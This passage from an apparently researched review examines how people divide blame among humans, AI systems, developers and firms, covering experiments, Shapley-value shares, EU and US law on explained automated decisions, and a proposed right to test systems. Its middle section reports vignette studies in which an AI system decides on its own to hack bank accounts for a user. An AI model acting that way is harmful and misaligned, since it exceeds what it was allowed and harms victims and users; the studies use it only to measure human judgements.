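In the second experiment, 501 people did a similar task. Three groups each saw a different kind of visual explanation and a fourth saw none. The group without explanations gave the AI 4.72, while the others gave it between 4.53 and 4.62. These differences, of 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations, could easily have arisen by chance, and the researchers concluded that they had failed to replicate their first result. However, all three differences were in the same direction as before, and the margin of error around each included a reduction as large as the original one, so the second experiment doesn't show that the first result was due to chance.

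The researchers had also changed several things at once. They tested explanations separately instead of in combination, turned the task into a game, and also asked about blame for the developers and the friend. The friend in the new story was a mushroom enthusiast, who might have been expected to recognise a poisonous one.

### Why the results differ

Sample size probably isn't the reason. Lima and colleagues chose group sizes that could detect an effect of 0.5, so each experiment could easily have missed one of 0.25. But about 770 of their participants read either a plain reason or none, and pooling them gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.14.

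A more likely reason is the participants' position in the story. In the hiring and hospital experiments, they judged an organisation's decision about a stranger. In the mushroom experiments, they used the app themselves and then imagined making the fatal choice, so they could compare the app's responsibility with their own.

The explanations also differed in whether the user could check them. Taylor was given a sentence that she had no means of checking. The mushroom app's highlighting could reveal a mistake, for instance if it picked out the grass beside the mushroom. Mara and colleagues suggest that such clues make it harder to scapegoat the AI, because the user could have noticed the problem. If so, explanations should also have increased self-blame. Self-blame in the first experiment was 5.34 without explanations and 5.53 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

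Participants also only imagined the mushroom that poisoned the friend and never saw an explanation of it, so their lower blame for the AI didn't come from a visible warning about that mistake. They may simply have formed a better opinion of an app that explained its answers.

Together, the five experiments suggest that having an explanation usually has little effect on blame, and that what the explanation reveals matters more. An explanation that shows a widely accepted rule was broken gives people a reason to blame somebody.

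Whether people blame a machine at all seems to depend largely on what they already think about machines. Lima and colleagues categorised participants' written reasons for their ratings. People who stressed the machine's role gave it about 1.8 points more blame, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included these reasons accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3 per cent without them. This comparison overstates how much the reasons explain, because people wrote them to justify ratings they had just given.

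Neither set of experiments found much evidence that people blame a machine to excuse humans. Lima and colleagues found that people who stressed the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more than others did. In the second mushroom experiment, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), while blame for the AI was unrelated to self-blame (0.01). But participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the machine more without blaming anyone else less, which isn't possible when a forum divides a bill between the parties.

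### The person who is supposed to catch the mistake

An explanation could also help people checking an AI system's advice to reject it when it is wrong, but none of these blame experiments reports whether it did. Lima and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on algorithms, particularly those that provided explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, which would worsen the problem Dell'Acqua found among recruiters who used accurate software.

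The kind of explanation may matter here. Mara and colleagues point out that their app used what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls a "recommend and defend" approach. It gave one answer and the evidence for it, which is little help to a user who suspects that the answer is wrong. An app that also explained why it rejected the other answer would let the user compare the two. Buijsman similarly prefers explanations that make an answer easier to check.

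Helping people notice mistakes could also make them more blameworthy. In the second mushroom experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they could have recognised that the app was wrong, and those who gave higher ratings tended to blame themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.17). People who saw similar mushrooms as examples blamed themselves most, at 4.95 compared with 4.61 for people without explanations, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

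People can wrongly believe that a mistake could have been spotted. Suppose a hospital adds explanations that don't help its nurses detect errors but lead managers and patients to think the nurses should have detected them. The nurses would then get more of the blame without having more control over the outcome. None of these experiments tested this directly, but people do seem ready to expect a lot of whoever works beside a machine.

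*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this expectation with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a serious or minor mistake. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not indicate which member was at fault. Some participants imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility, while others rated an employee's, using sliders from 0 to 100.

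| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with a human | Paired with an AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information | Another employee | 51.4 | About 65 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
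| Discriminatory lending | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, the person bore more responsibility when the other team member was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues present this effect as strong enough to overcome people's usual tendency to shift blame away from themselves. This somewhat overstates the result in the first row, where people paired with an AI avoided responsibility less than people paired with a colleague but still put themselves just below the middle of the scale, meaning they didn't take most of the responsibility.

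The researchers think perceived autonomy explains the difference. People saw the human member as freer to decide, and in the experiment with 602 participants, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point average difference. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it, so they can't be sure it caused the difference. They also didn't register their plans in advance.

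The sliders may have strengthened the effect, because they offered no way to hold the bank, the AI's developer or a manager responsible. Someone who thought it silly to hold software responsible could only move the slider towards the human. A company would create the same problem if it investigated a mistake by asking only whether the loan officer or the system was responsible.

### Who did what, and who else was involved

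When a story makes clear that the AI chose to do wrong, people often blame it more than the human user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe five experiments using stories about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts after a conversation with a user. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each agent caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how well each agent could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without it.

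When Henry asked only for money and the AI decided to steal it, people rated the AI's blame at 74 and Henry's at 50. When Henry told the AI to hack the bank, they rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. The AI carried out the hack in both cases, so people weren't assigning blame based only on who carried it out.

This helps explain the apparent conflict with the loan experiments. In those, nobody knew which team member had made the mistake, and participants blamed the human. Carro and Lagnado told their participants exactly what each agent had done, and participants put more of the blame on the one that had chosen the crime. A good record of each agent's actions might therefore protect a human from unfair blame when the machine caused the error, although these experiments didn't compare a vague account with a precise one.

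The researchers then added the AI's developer, which had failed to carry out proper security tests. In the version where the AI chose the crime, the developer's blame rating was 82, higher than the AI's or Henry's. Henry's rating fell from 50 to 36, even though the new story gave him an additional fault by having him leave the AI unsupervised while he went shopping.

Another experiment left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell further, to 28, while the tool received 79 and the language model 70. When Henry had ordered the hack, however, neither change significantly affected his blame.

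These results fit the concern that whoever writes the list of agents can influence where blame falls. But each comparison is between separate experiments, and the participants in the later ones were on average about eight years older. The evidence about the developer is also fairly weak. The fall in Henry's blame was only just statistically significant, without correction for the number of tests. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowered ratings for Henry but not for the AI, but the two changes did not differ reliably in a direct test. The effect of splitting the AI in two was larger and more convincing.

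Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 Americans as mock jurors to consider whether a party had been careless, had made a difference to the harm and could have foreseen it. Each juror then divided 100 per cent of the fault in two cases, including one in which an AI agent deleted important business data. At first, jurors could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other parties.

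Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the attention checks, 36 per cent had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Three jurors who began with identical percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript redistributed the AI's share in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Company takes over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
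| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| More goes to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The choice between these divisions could greatly affect compensation. Suppose the victim lost 100,000 dollars, a court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and each other party pays only for its own share. Under the second row, the victim would recover 90,000 dollars, including 55,000 from the company. Under the last row, the victim would recover 75,000, including 30,000 from the company.

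Jurors blamed the AI in 97 cases, and how often they then moved its fault unfairly depends on the standard. If the company should have taken on all of the AI's fault, jurors unfairly moved some of it to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of those cases. If everyone else's share should have risen in proportion, they did so in 27 per cent. The 73 per cent includes jurors who only scaled up their original answers.

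The experiment also had no group of jurors who divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times. People rarely give exactly the same percentages twice, and an increase of little more than one point could count as a shift, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency. It would still be risky for a forum to delete a machine's contribution from a list and expect the machine's share of the fault to go to the company responsible for it.

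### Comparing people's judgements with Shapley shares

A forum might find contribution scores more acceptable if they matched how people already divide responsibility in groups, and to some extent they do. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people held each agent less responsible when several agents' actions would each have been enough to produce the outcome. The Shapley value also gives each agent a smaller share when more agents could have prevented a loss.

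Carro and Lagnado's data allow a rough comparison because they asked how likely the losses would have been without each agent's contribution, which is close to the information a Shapley calculation needs. When the AI chose the crime, the average answers were 41 per cent without Henry and 19 per cent without the AI. If the losses were impossible with both absent, removing Henry first cuts the risk from 100 per cent to 41, a drop of 59 points. Removing him after the AI cuts it from 19 per cent to zero. Henry's Shapley share is the average of the two drops, 39 per cent.

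The table shows the same calculation for two stories about Henry's requests to the AI and two with the roles swapped. It also gives each agent's average causality and blame ratings as percentages of the two agents' totals.

| Story | Human's Shapley share (%) | Human's share of causality ratings (%) | Human's share of blame ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to hack the bank | 49 | 57 | 65 |
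| A person asks an AI for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| An AI tells a person to hack the bank | 51 | 60 | 60 |
| An AI asks a person for money, and the person chooses to hack the bank | 62 | 77 | 78 |

The blame people assigned closely matched the Shapley share only in the second row. They gave the human more than the Shapley share in every story where the human intended a crime. They also treated humans and machines differently (second and fourth rows). An AI that chose the crime received about 60 per cent of the blame and a person who did the same received 78 per cent, although the Shapley share was about 61 per cent for both.

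This calculation is limited because participants gave separate ratings without trying to make them add up to 100, and because an average of many people's guesses isn't a probability that any one of them believed. Still, the departures are in the direction Thompson's account of responsibility would predict, since blame depends on intention and freedom to choose as well as on causation.

The mock jurors' answers support the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether each party had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to prevent it. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one that a juror credited with more of these obligations and capacities received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent if the juror's fault percentages had been shuffled at random among the parties.

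But parties with identical answers often received different amounts of blame. Their shares were within 10 points in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent after random shuffling. This shows that a short list of factors can predict who will get more of the blame much better than it can predict the percentages. It doesn't directly test Shapley's symmetry axiom, because two parties can have the same yes-or-no answers and still contribute different amounts. The loan experiments come closer to testing it. The two team members had the same task and no mistake distinguished them, but participants still held a human more responsible than an AI.

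A score that differs from people's judgements isn't necessarily wrong. People may be biased against humans who work with machines, and a causal calculation could help correct for that. Or they may be considering duties and intentions that the score omits. An investigator can't tell which from the size of the disagreement.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published trial in which a contribution explanation changed a sanction, a correction or an appeal. The mock-juror experiment came closest to a sanction. In its last stage, jurors learned how the law would convert the fault percentages they assigned into money, and a calculator showed them the amounts as they typed. Some rules had a threshold, such as one that denies compensation to a victim with at least half the fault.

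The jurors rarely moved their percentages across such a threshold after learning about it. Those who did gave new arguments about the case and didn't mention the rule or the money. Real juries may respond more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above half in places where that would end the claim. That finding comes from comparing places, so other differences between them could explain it. If jurors do adjust percentages to reach a result they want, they could also accept or dispute a contribution score depending on whether it supports that result.

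However, the mock jurors produced their own percentages and were not given a calculated score. Chen and colleagues showed 36 participants explanations of which agents mattered, but the participants judged replays of games and did not decide on a penalty or a repair. Carro and Lagnado described each agent's actions to their participants and measured blame, but they did not ask for a sanction either.

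A useful trial could start with the red-light crash described earlier, in which Niu and colleagues' method gives the whole score to the driver who had right of way. One group of mock jurors would receive the ordinary evidence, a second would also receive the score, and a third would also learn that the score assumes everyone drives safely after the stage being assessed. If the score made jurors assign more fault to the driver who had right of way, and explaining the assumption removed that effect, the jurors who saw only the score would have mistaken a causal measure for a judgement of fault. Researchers could give engineers the same three sets of evidence and measure whether they chose a repair that prevented more crashes.

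## What the law requires, and whether explanations help people challenge decisions

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have given people rights to explanations of automated decisions without waiting for such a trial. Legal cases offer some evidence about whether explanations help people challenge decisions.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's main ruling on the subject is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month. It based the refusal on an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

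CK relied on two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see their data and, when they face such a decision, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

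The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The firm went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK had to sue again.

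The firm's information also contradicted the refusal. It showed that CK had very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information the firm had to disclose and whether CK must be able to check that it was true.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" seems to rule out an after-the-fact guess like the one made by Babic and Cohen's parole clerk. If the Vienna court finds that CK's real assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain how it reached the real one.

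An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended disclosing the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also recommended that the firm list the scores it calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK needs to understand the reasons for the decision to contest it.

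The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, a firm could tell an applicant that she scored 48 when she needed 50, and that two more years at the same address would have raised her score to 53. Sending only SHAP attributions may not be enough, because attributions don't reliably show how a change in the data would affect the score.

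The ruling gives CK less help in checking whether the explanation is true. She can inspect her own data for mistakes, but the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let her recalculate the score and compare it with other people's. Even if most applicants could not use a formula, an expert working for one of them may need it.

A firm cannot withhold all information by citing trade secrets. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests involved and decides how much CK may see, so it may see evidence that CK cannot. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

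The ruling came more than five years after CK first won in court. It left the Vienna court to decide what she should receive, and it did not order anyone to give her a phone contract.

### The role of the AI system

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but in many refusals a person looks at a score before deciding. Article 86 of the AI Act can apply to these as well. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one used for recruitment or credit scoring, though one category on the list is exempt. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.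 The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone in CK's position would probably still use the GDPR.

An explanation of the system's role resembles a contribution explanation because it treats the system as one contributor to a decision that may also have involved people. A list of input features can show why a score was low but not how the score affected the decision.

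Article 86 doesn't require a percentage, and a percentage might be of little use to the applicant. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer signs the refusal. The officer would have approved the loan if the software had recommended approval, and could also have overruled the software. Either could have prevented the refusal, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, or 50%. The shares would be the same whether officers study every file for half an hour or overrule the software twice in 10,000 cases. An applicant deciding whether to ask for a proper human review would want to know which is true of her bank.

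Article 86 also requires less than a full explanation of each agent's contribution. It explicitly covers only the AI system's role, and it is unclear whether the "main elements" of a decision include the part played by the firm that supplied the data or the manager who set the threshold.

The right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but there is some legal doubt. The EU amended the Act shortly before that date with a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Recital 40 of the official text (Council of the EU, 2026) confirms the general date but postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The delay doesn't seem to cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter and isn't mentioned in the recital.

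The doubt arises because the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until December 2027, and so owes no explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the recital's reason for the delay is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, neither of which a bank needs to explain why it refused a loan. Neither Article 86 nor the recital settles the question, so a court may have to decide.

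The Act gives regulators stronger access to evidence than Article 86 gives applicants. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documentation about Annex III systems (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). They send the request to the authority that supervises the market, which must obtain the documents from the system's provider or user where necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore do better to complain to such a body than to study the explanation she receives.

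American lenders must also give reasons when they refuse credit. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes the notices required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. These name specific factors, such as a high ratio of debt to income. Consumers can dispute errors in their records, and do so about 8 million times a year. But the notice doesn't let an applicant confirm that the lender calculated the ratio correctly, test whether correcting a debt would change the decision, or compare her treatment with that of similar people.

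### What 168 cases show

Stewart, an independent researcher, argues that people need evidence more than explanations. He surveyed 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, most of them American, in areas including jobs, housing, credit, policing and welfare. For each dispute, he recorded whether the challengers had evidence access, meaning data, outputs or tests they could use to check the decision. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

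Of the 120 cases in his main table that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 with evidence access and 1 of 11 without it. Stewart also rated the explanations that organisations had given. Successes divide as follows:

| Explanation | With evidence access | Without evidence access |
|---|---|---|
| Specific factors, with weights, thresholds or amounts | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General categories of factors | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
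| None, or only a description of the procedure | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

The quality of the explanation was not associated with success. Four challengers received detailed explanations but had no evidence, and all four lost. But four is a very small number, and nearly everyone with evidence won, so better explanations could have done little to improve their results. The survey also includes only people who brought a challenge. An explanation may have its main effect earlier, by alerting someone that a decision was wrong, as a friend's remark about a "red" score did for Kyle Behm.

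Stewart says the difference between cases with and without evidence almost certainly reflects how cases enter the survey, and doesn't show that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Challengers may drop a case when the evidence shows that the organisation did nothing wrong, so that case never counts as a failure. Organisations may settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. The government agencies in the survey had evidence in every case that ended, but agencies can also choose cases they expect to win.

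The coding rules may add to the effect. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. A specific claim also tends to come with a stronger case, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

According to the case list, challengers without evidence lost three cases because of arbitration, all against Uber or Lyft. No court would hear these challengers, and it isn't clear that evidence would have changed that.

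Stewart coded every case alone. Two weeks later he recoded 50 of them and reached the same result for evidence access in 47, the outcome in 48 and the explanation in 44. So he applied his rules fairly consistently, but an independent coder might have applied them differently. For example, the survey lists CK's case as a success with full evidence access, although the judgment doesn't record that she had received the formula or anyone else's scores.

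The survey's figures also disagree with one another. The main table has 120 finished cases, with 10 defeats for challengers without evidence, while the table on explanations has 121 and 12. Counting the individual entries in the appendix gives a third result:

| Part of the survey | Successes with evidence access | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Main table | 101 of 109 | 1 of 11 |
| Table on explanations | 101 of 108 | 1 of 13 |
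| Entries in the case list | 94 of 101 | 1 of 14 |

The text describes three cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as lost despite access to evidence, but the case list records no access in any of them. The difference between the groups is large in every count, so these errors don't change the general pattern, but they do make the exact percentages unreliable.

Evidence was not always enough for a challenge to succeed. Stewart includes six cases against online platforms that the challengers lost even though, he says, they had full access to the evidence. He attributes the losses to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore argues that a challenger must both obtain evidence and find a law that makes the proven conduct unlawful.

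### What evidence made possible

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin defendant whose sentence was influenced by COMPAS, the risk-scoring software also used in the tests of SHAP and LIME. According to Stewart, the state's Supreme Court acknowledged that the software's secrecy was a problem but allowed judges to use it. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighted his details or compare his score with those of similar defendants. A list of the main factors would not have helped him much, because it might have shown that his age counted against him but not whether the software treated other people of his age the same way.

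In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, obtained a $365,000 settlement. According to Stewart, the agency could show that the company's hiring software systematically filtered out applicants over 55 because it could examine results for many people. A single rejected applicant aged 60 could not have seen this pattern. If the company had told her that she lacked experience, that explanation might have kept her from suspecting age discrimination.

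The agency could find the pattern from the applicants' ages and results, without an explanation or the program's code. But it was also a federal agency enforcing a clear ban on age discrimination, whereas Loomis was a defendant objecting to one influence on his sentence. He might have lost even with complete access to COMPAS.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people who receive an adverse decision test the system themselves. They would have 30 days to request access to a separate copy of the system and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. For each one, the copy would return a score, a margin of uncertainty and a ranking, without revealing the model or anyone else's data. The copy would have to be the version of the system that made the original decision. If the organisation had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in the applicant's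 favour.

The judges in CK's case suggested something similar, but under their version the firm would choose which changes to describe. A lender could tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped without mentioning that a different name would have too. Under Stewart's proposal, she could test a different name herself.

His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes one detail at a time:

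| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older programming technologies to newer ones | 0.69 |

Changing the graduation year turns Maria's rejection into a pass, which would give her grounds for an appeal. She would also have grounds if a change moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was close to the threshold, or if at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and an independent reviewer would decide whether the justification was good enough.

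One objection is that a higher score for the version with the newer technologies in Maria's last test isn't necessarily unfair, because an employer may reasonably prefer someone who knows them. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference. He would let regulators specify standard tests and leave disputed ones to the reviewer.

Changing one detail can also create an unrealistic application. Someone who graduated in 2011 is unlikely to have 25 years of professional experience, and a model may respond erratically to a combination that was not in its training data. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen people.

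Another problem is that random variation could trigger reviews. Stewart estimates that about 40 per cent of changes would trigger a review if the limit were 10 percentile points, and about 8 per cent if it were 20. He proposes 15. Even at 8 per cent, an applicant who ran 50 independent tests would have a 98 per cent chance of triggering at least one review. Real tests would not be fully independent, so the true figure might be lower, but most determined applicants could probably find grounds for an appeal. Requiring applicants to repeat a successful test, or to name the suspected factor in advance, would make the result more convincing.

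People might also use the tests to cheat. Stewart thinks 50 attempts are too few to reconstruct a complex model, although applicants could pool their results. For fraud detection and national security, he would let only licensed representatives or regulators run the tests. He points out that American campaigners have tested landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of applicants who differ only in a characteristic such as race, without the widespread cheating that critics feared. But landlords' decisions are fairly simple, and the testers are trained. Someone who has just lost a job or a home may not know what to test, so Stewart also proposes standard sets of tests and publicly funded help.

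Organisations could also cheat by using a fairer model to answer test applications, as in the audits that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and suggests surprise inspections, compulsory records and penalties.

None of the 168 cases tests the proposal, because the challengers got their evidence in other ways, such as through court orders, regulators' investigations and audits. His data cannot show how many people would use the right or how often it would change a decision.

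### Checking stated reasons against the law

Maria's tests would show how a system behaves, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether that behaviour was lawful. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) proposes software that checks a public agency's stated reason for a decision against the legal rules. Its example is CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, whose county offices must send a written explanation when they refuse or end benefits.

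OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, then translates the county's explanation into the same form. A conventional program combines these with the facts of the case and checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the program lists a small set of conflicting rules with their references in the regulations.

In one case, a county ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned 728.11 dollars a month and received 1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of 2,678.41. The program compared this total with the limit of 2,082 dollars and accepted the explanation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the decision to an approval but kept the explanation. The program rejected this version and identified the income rule.

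They did the same with 50 cases from the state's public record of appeals, ten for each of five kinds of rule. The program distinguished the original cases from the reversed ones about 98 per cent of the time, but it was worse at identifying the relevant rule. On a measure that penalises both missed rules and wrongly included ones, where 1 is perfect, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

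This was an easy test, because anyone can see that a high income doesn't justify approving benefits for people with low incomes. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla claim that their method detects violations even when an explanation looks reasonable to people, but the reversed cases don't test this. A harder set would include notices with an outdated limit, a miscounted household or a missed exemption. Comparing the program's answers with the hearing judges' rulings would also show whether it finds the mistakes that matter in real appeals.

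The income case shows how the program could miss a mistake. The hearing record lists two income limits for a household of one, an ordinary limit of 1,354 dollars and a limit of 2,082 dollars for people who qualify under a more generous category. The man's income was above both. But for someone with an income of 1,700 dollars, the decision would depend on which limit applied, and the program would accept a refusal if someone had entered the lower limit by mistake. The man complained that he had been told his unemployment benefit would not count as income. A program that receives the total income as a fact cannot assess that complaint.

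Unlike feature attributions, the proposal checks whether a reason is legally valid, which is part of justifying a decision. Its output also gives an applicant a specific rule to cite in an appeal. The approach works best for rules with clear conditions, like the clinical trial criteria that VERDICT handles. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that it cannot capture legal standards that require discretion, and that a mistake in translation can lead to a wrong result.

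The check also can't show whether the stated reason was the real one. They suggest that agencies could run it before sending their notices, which would catch some honest mistakes. But an agency could also keep rewriting a notice until it passed, while the software that made the decision kept using a different reason. An applicant would need to test both what influenced the decision and whether the law allows it.

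### A claimant facing several firms

One company scored CK and another refused her, and someone in her position may not know which to challenge. The Court of Justice addressed the scoring firm's duty to explain its assessment. Article 86 places a duty to explain on the organisation that uses an AI system and takes the decision. Neither the ruling nor Article 86 expressly requires the firms to explain together how their actions combined.

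A variation on CK's case shows how a contribution explanation could help here. Suppose a phone company gets credit scores from a credit agency, which gets its data from a data firm. The data firm has recorded someone else's debt against an applicant, which lowers her score by 5 points. The phone company requires 70 points from new customers and 65 from existing ones, and has wrongly treated her as new. The credit agency has made no mistake with the data it received.

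| What the firms correct | Her score | Score required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 70 | Refused |
| The false debt | 67 | 70 | Refused |
| Her customer status | 62 | 65 | Refused |
| Both | 67 | 65 | Accepted |

If she complains to the data firm, it can truthfully answer that correcting the debt alone would not have got her the contract. The phone company can say the same about correcting her customer status. Explanations that describe one change at a time, or cover only one firm's part, would not show her that she needs both corrections. The table does, and it also shows which firm must make each one.

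The Shapley value gives the data firm and the phone company 0.5 each and the credit agency zero, which is correct because the agency had no part in the mistake. But, as with the two cars, equal scores don't show whether one correction would have been enough, so she needs the table to know whether to pursue one firm or both.

The shares could matter more if she claims compensation. If the law lets her recover the whole loss from either firm, the firms can argue about the division afterwards without involving her. If each firm owes only its own share, she has to prove the shares before she can recover everything, and she loses half if one firm has gone bankrupt.

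Neither firm can produce the table alone, because only the credit agency knows how the debt affected the score and only the phone company knows which threshold it applied. Both may claim that these details are trade secrets. A court could require each firm to disclose its part confidentially, as the Court of Justice requires when a firm makes this claim. The court could then work out the combinations itself. But the applicant would have to persuade the court to examine both firms at once, which is difficult if she doesn't yet know that the second firm made a mistake.
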